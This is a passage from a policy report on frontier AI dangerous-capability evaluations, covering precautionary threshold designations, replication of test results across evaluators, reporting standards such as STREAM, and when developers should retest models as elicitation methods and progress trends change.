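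A precautionary designation can also hide those limits. Anthropic could decide on Opus 4 without repairing the cut-offs in its planning trial, because the safeguards went ahead anyway. OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since the GPT-5 series began in August 2025, and more than a year later it still describes the decision as precautionary. Some of its tests have since become too easy, and the laboratory evidence that could confirm or reverse the decision is still missing for current models. OpenAI avoided this in the Astra cyber decision, where it followed its precaution with harder tests and reached a finding in 25 days. But laboratory trials are much slower than cyber tests.

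A developer that applies stronger protections as a precaution still has to show that its model hasn't crossed the next threshold. After Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, it had to show that the model didn't require ASL-4, the next level up. The tests it relied on had their own problems. For example, models could sometimes solve computational biology tasks by finding the answers in published papers. OpenAI's cut-offs for Critical biology are in a similar position. At the highest threshold, there is no further level to apply as a precaution, so a developer that can't rule out a crossing has to either stop or rely on weak evidence.

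A capability label can become ambiguous when a company applies it to models that only might have reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and said it had no definitive evidence of High capability, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A reader who saw only his post would think the company had found that the model reached the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had. The difference affects whether the company kept its earlier promises, since a promise about models that reach a level may not cover models that only might have.

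The label becomes even less informative if developers routinely apply it as a precaution. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI had announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That is a sensible way to prepare safeguards, but if every new model gets the label, governments and customers can no longer use it to tell which models are more dangerous than their predecessors.

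Barnett and Thiergart propose a much stricter response to the same uncertainty. They want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind a safety claim, including that the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule would probably halt most work on advanced models. A precautionary designation instead lets the work continue with stronger protections, which is reasonable only if those protections would be adequate for a model that really had crossed the threshold.

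A developer could adopt their demand for disclosure without the automatic halt. It could publish its safeguards separately from its capability verdict, which could be "below", "crossed" or "undetermined". For an undetermined model, it would also publish its estimate of p, its least certain assumption, the test that could settle the question and a date for running it. Astra's entry for High biology would be "safeguards in force, crossing undetermined, laboratory trial needed", and its entry for Critical cyber would be "crossed".

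## Repeating the tests: other evaluators and later dates

Developers usually decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold based on tests that they or their contractors run in the weeks before a release. The result may be different if another evaluator tests the same model, or if the first evaluator tests it again a year later.

### Three institutes and two models

The joint exercise that compared prompts and tools had nine participants: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests. These three teams first ran both models with common settings to check that their set-ups matched, then varied different settings. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how much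 each setting matters than of how much three teams' results would differ if each designed its own test.

The clearest surprise was that doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles. Model E mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself, and in 55% of all its attempts, consecutive steps of its written reasoning were nearly identical. It had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, and an evaluator who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the budget was too small. Model F hit the lower limit in only 19% of its failures on the same puzzles, often because it gave up first.

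The two models also reacted differently to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that the difference came from other settings, which limited Model F to the most likely words but did not limit Model E. A second team that copied the temperature but not those other settings might get a different result. The exercise's list of key findings could also mislead that team, because it attributes the drop to Model F.

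Removing the Python tool barely changed the scores but greatly increased token use. On Intercode, the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model E used 13 times as many tokens without the tool, and Model F used 120 times as many. A team that lacked the tool and also had a tight token budget would probably have seen scores fall much further than either change alone suggests.

Faults in the test environment also affected the scores and the gap between models. One Intercode puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Leaving out those failures would raise the plain-prompt Intercode scores from 67.5% to about 70% for Model E and from 56.5% to about 68% for Model F, removing most of Model E's lead. This overcorrects, because the models could still have solved the puzzles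 another way.

The other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, compared human graders with two AI graders. In the Farsi tests, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 22% of tasks and the other on 27%. When the second AI grader disagreed, it was usually too lenient about fraud but more often too strict than too lenient about leaks. Replacing an automated grader can therefore raise scores on one test and lower them on another.

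### One model, two scores

OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio later got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point to the answer format as an explanation in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer, while SecureBio had them pick every correct statement, which is much harder. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, and the questions also differed slightly.

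SecureBio's scores were lower but gave more cause for concern. On OpenAI's version, o3 appeared no better than its predecessor, perhaps because the easier format no longer distinguished between the models. SecureBio found a nine-point improvement. The expert virologists, who had averaged 22%, had taken the harder version, so their average can be compared directly with SecureBio's scores but not with OpenAI's 59%.

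Two teams' scores can also differ by chance. Suppose both teams run the same 40 tasks once, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each. At the usual 95% level, chance alone could make their scores differ by up to 22 percentage points. With five runs of each task, this falls to about 10 points, and with ten runs to about 7. Seah and colleagues saw little benefit beyond five runs, but the further drop from 10 points to 7 could matter for a model close to a cut-off. Repeated runs are useful in any case, because the models in their study succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the Intercode puzzles.

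When two teams get different scores, the second team can look for the cause by copying the first team's set-up exactly and then changing one element at a time. If the copy gives the original score, the cause is one of the elements that differed between the teams' original set-ups. If it doesn't, the likely causes are chance, a setting that the first team didn't publish or a different version of the model.

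Averaging the two teams' scores would usually be a mistake. If they used the same questions and scoring, the higher score is the better guide to what the model can do, unless it comes from leaked answers or a marking error.

Outsiders learn about disagreements only if evaluators can publish them. SecureBio follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard and its own rules on independence and transparency. It published its pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI and plans to do the same for other models when it considers this necessary and helpful. If evaluators needed a developer's permission to publish, readers would probably see more agreement than there was.

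### What a second team needs to know

McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard to give outsiders enough detail to judge a biological or chemical test, and in many cases to repeat it. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison group and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. The developer has to put the information in the model report itself, because readers may miss details scattered across other documents. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test could still meet every criterion if the developer reported it thoroughly.

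Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately before all three discussed the scores, and they invited the companies to object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had done at least part of what the standard asks. No single test came close to that total:

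| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long written answers on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for replication, because a second team that gets a higher score than the developer did can't tell whether that score would have changed the developer's conclusion.

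Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the other three. Reed and colleagues point out that one of these comparisons favors the model, because the human experts took the harder version of the virology test.

The study covers only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. AISI found in 2026 that 42 of 61 documents gave no token budget, which suggests that elicitation is still poorly reported.

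Some of the missing details are sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public gets the main findings, the scores on public tests and the study's limitations. Trusted networks also get detailed methods and full threat models, while private datasets and specific weaknesses stay in the most restricted tier. Under this scheme, the public can't see much of what a second team would need to repeat the tests.

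McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement about them. Such a statement can reassure readers that the elicitation was competent, but it doesn't let anyone else repeat the test. The independent body could also rerun part of the test.

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* made nine recommendations, some of which would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. One is a standard format for reporting biological uplift. Developers currently use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office struggles to compare their results. If the format included the number of successes and participants in each group, readers could calculate a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

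GovAI also wants developers to assess trusted access programmes, which give selected users a model on different terms from the public. If those users face fewer restrictions, a test of the public version with its filters on is weak evidence of what they can do. Other priorities are to report how well safeguards resist misuse, to link each capability threshold to a named response, and to set up procedures for monitoring models and handling incidents after release.

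### A checklist for a repeatable result

The following list adapts STREAM to cyber tests and human trials as well as question sets. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute, adds that evaluators should begin with the purpose of the test and the setting it is meant to inform. A developer should then publish:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test and any known differences from the released version;
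- the safeguards in place, the number of refusals and how the score treats them;
- the version of the test, the number of tasks, the answer format, any changes to the published method and one example, with sensitive parts removed;
- the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning data, including methods that didn't help;
- the temperature and any other limits on the model's choice of words;
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts, what the runs cost and how many hit a limit;
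- the number of runs, the average and best scores, and a confidence interval;
- who or what graded the answers, whether the graders knew where the answers came from, and how often they agreed;
- the size, qualifications, tools and time allowance of any human comparison group, and whether its members took the same test;
- any broken tasks or cheating, with scores that include and exclude the affected attempts;
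- the cut-off, when the developer chose it and what result would have changed the verdict;
- any outside results or interpretations that disagree with the developer's;
- what the developer has withheld and who has checked it;
- the date or event that will prompt the next test.

Testing a model both with and without its safeguards is useful even when the threshold concerns only what it can do without them. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable. A developer that tested only the version without refusals would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

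### How a result goes out of date

| Cause | What has changed | Problem with the old result or test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | The method | The score is too low | Rerun the test with the new method |
| A new version | The model | The score belongs to a different model | Test the new version |
| A leak | What later models have seen in training | Later scores are too high | Write new questions |
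| Saturation | How close models are to the maximum | Later gains don't show | Use a harder test |
| A corrected analysis | The calculation | The score may be too high or too low | Recalculate and review the verdict |

Better elicitation can change a result even when the model's weights stay the same, as Kang, Gwon and Park showed with their scaffold for models that stop early. Findings about methods can also become outdated. Seah and colleagues found that both models had largely stopped improving before they reached one million tokens, but warned that this might not hold for more capable models. AISI's later tests with budgets of 50 million tokens confirmed the warning.

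A new version of a model may keep the old name. AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, so evaluators need to name the checkpoint as well as the model.

Leaks and saturation can hide each other. If a model has seen half the answers in training, its score may rise even though its ability hasn't. If most models already score close to the maximum, a real improvement may not show. A developer that keeps using the same public questions for years could face both problems and be unable to distinguish them using the scores alone. A private set of new questions of the same difficulty would help, because a leak raises scores only on the old questions.

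Correcting an analysis can change whether a model is judged to be above a threshold, even with no new runs. In March 2026 METR corrected its time-horizon calculations, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, a model with a measured horizon of 9.5 hours would have been above it before the correction but could have dropped to 7.6 hours afterwards. Evaluators who keep the records of individual runs can recalculate old scores and check which judgments change.

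### A trend that kept speeding up

Estimates of progress also go out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet tell whether these results are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

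The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, well below the earlier estimate of eight. METR's software tasks provide some independent support, since AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. But two evaluators can agree on the rate of progress and still disagree about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. METR's correction, a 20% cut, is equivalent to only about six weeks of progress at that rate, but it could reverse the verdict on a model near the threshold.

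The doubling time affects how long a developer can safely wait between tests. If d is the doubling time, a model's horizon that starts a factor of k below the threshold will reach it after

T = d × log₂(k).

Suppose a developer's best model can do two-hour tasks and the threshold is 16 hours, so k is 8. Reaching the threshold takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate. If the model is only a factor of two below the threshold, the times are 8 months and 4.7 months. A developer that tests every six months would then run its next test before reaching the threshold at the November rate, but after reaching it at the February rate.

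This formula describes a series of new models. It doesn't predict how quickly people will find better ways to elicit capabilities from a model that is already available. Progress between models also comes in jumps, so a schedule based on the average trend can miss a large jump. Developers need to test each new frontier model regardless of the trend, and use the trend mainly to decide when to start preparing safeguards.

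### When to test again

A rule to retest after a set interval is the easiest for outsiders to check. It can catch improvements that nobody measured, but the interval may be too long when progress is fast, and retesting may be wasteful when little has changed.

A rule based on compute can require a test during training, before a much larger model is finished. But it misses most gains from prompts, tools, scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning, because these add little or nothing to the training compute.

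A third kind of rule requires a new test when a better elicitation method appears. This rule is the most relevant for a model with fixed weights, but someone has to decide which methods count. Evaluators could try each new method on a few representative tasks, much as Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials to choose settings before a full test. If the method raises the score by more than the gap between the model's score and its cut-off, they would repeat the whole test. They should also add up smaller gains. If a model is 12 points below its cut-off, a single five-point gain would not require a new test, but three together could raise its score above the cut-off.

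Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company changed the three-month interval to six months' worth of such progress. At AISI's February 2026 rate, task length grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six, so the longer interval would call for a larger safety margin.

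Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026. GovAI reports that the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy doesn't prescribe the tests, so a new report could rely partly on old results if the company still found them convincing. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomes the removal of some old requirements that they felt were distorting the company's safety work. A fixed schedule can distort that work if staff have to repeat a saturated test because it is due.

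Outside review could reveal whether old results are still good enough. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, according to the company's log of policy changes. The trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also approve the reviewers. A reviewer can spot an out-of-date test by reading the report, but would need access to the model to find out how much the result has changed.

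The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU Code, is based on the principle that signatories should continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories must update a model report if they have reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computation during use, serious incidents and advances in testing methods. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and the ways people can use it haven't changed.

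The Code's list of events covers more of the ways a test result can become outdated than Anthropic's earlier rule did. But the developer is usually the first to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, a developer could argue that the model's capabilities are the same and only the method of eliciting them has changed. Defining capability to include what users could achieve with known methods would remove that argument.

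Safeguards need repeat tests too. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers' methods can improve while a model's capabilities stay the same, so protections that worked at release may later fail. A developer that retests only the model's capabilities could miss a new way around its filters.

When a developer tests again, it often changes both the model and the method. To separate the two effects, it can run the old model with the new method. Suppose the old model scored 40% with last year's scaffold, and the new model scores 58% with this year's. If the old model scores 52% with this year's scaffold, 12 of the 18 points come from the scaffold and 6 from the model. If the threshold is 50%, the old model is now over it too, and the developer has to review the safeguards on a model that it may have released a year ago. Outside evaluators can make the same comparison only if the developer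 still gives them access to the old model.
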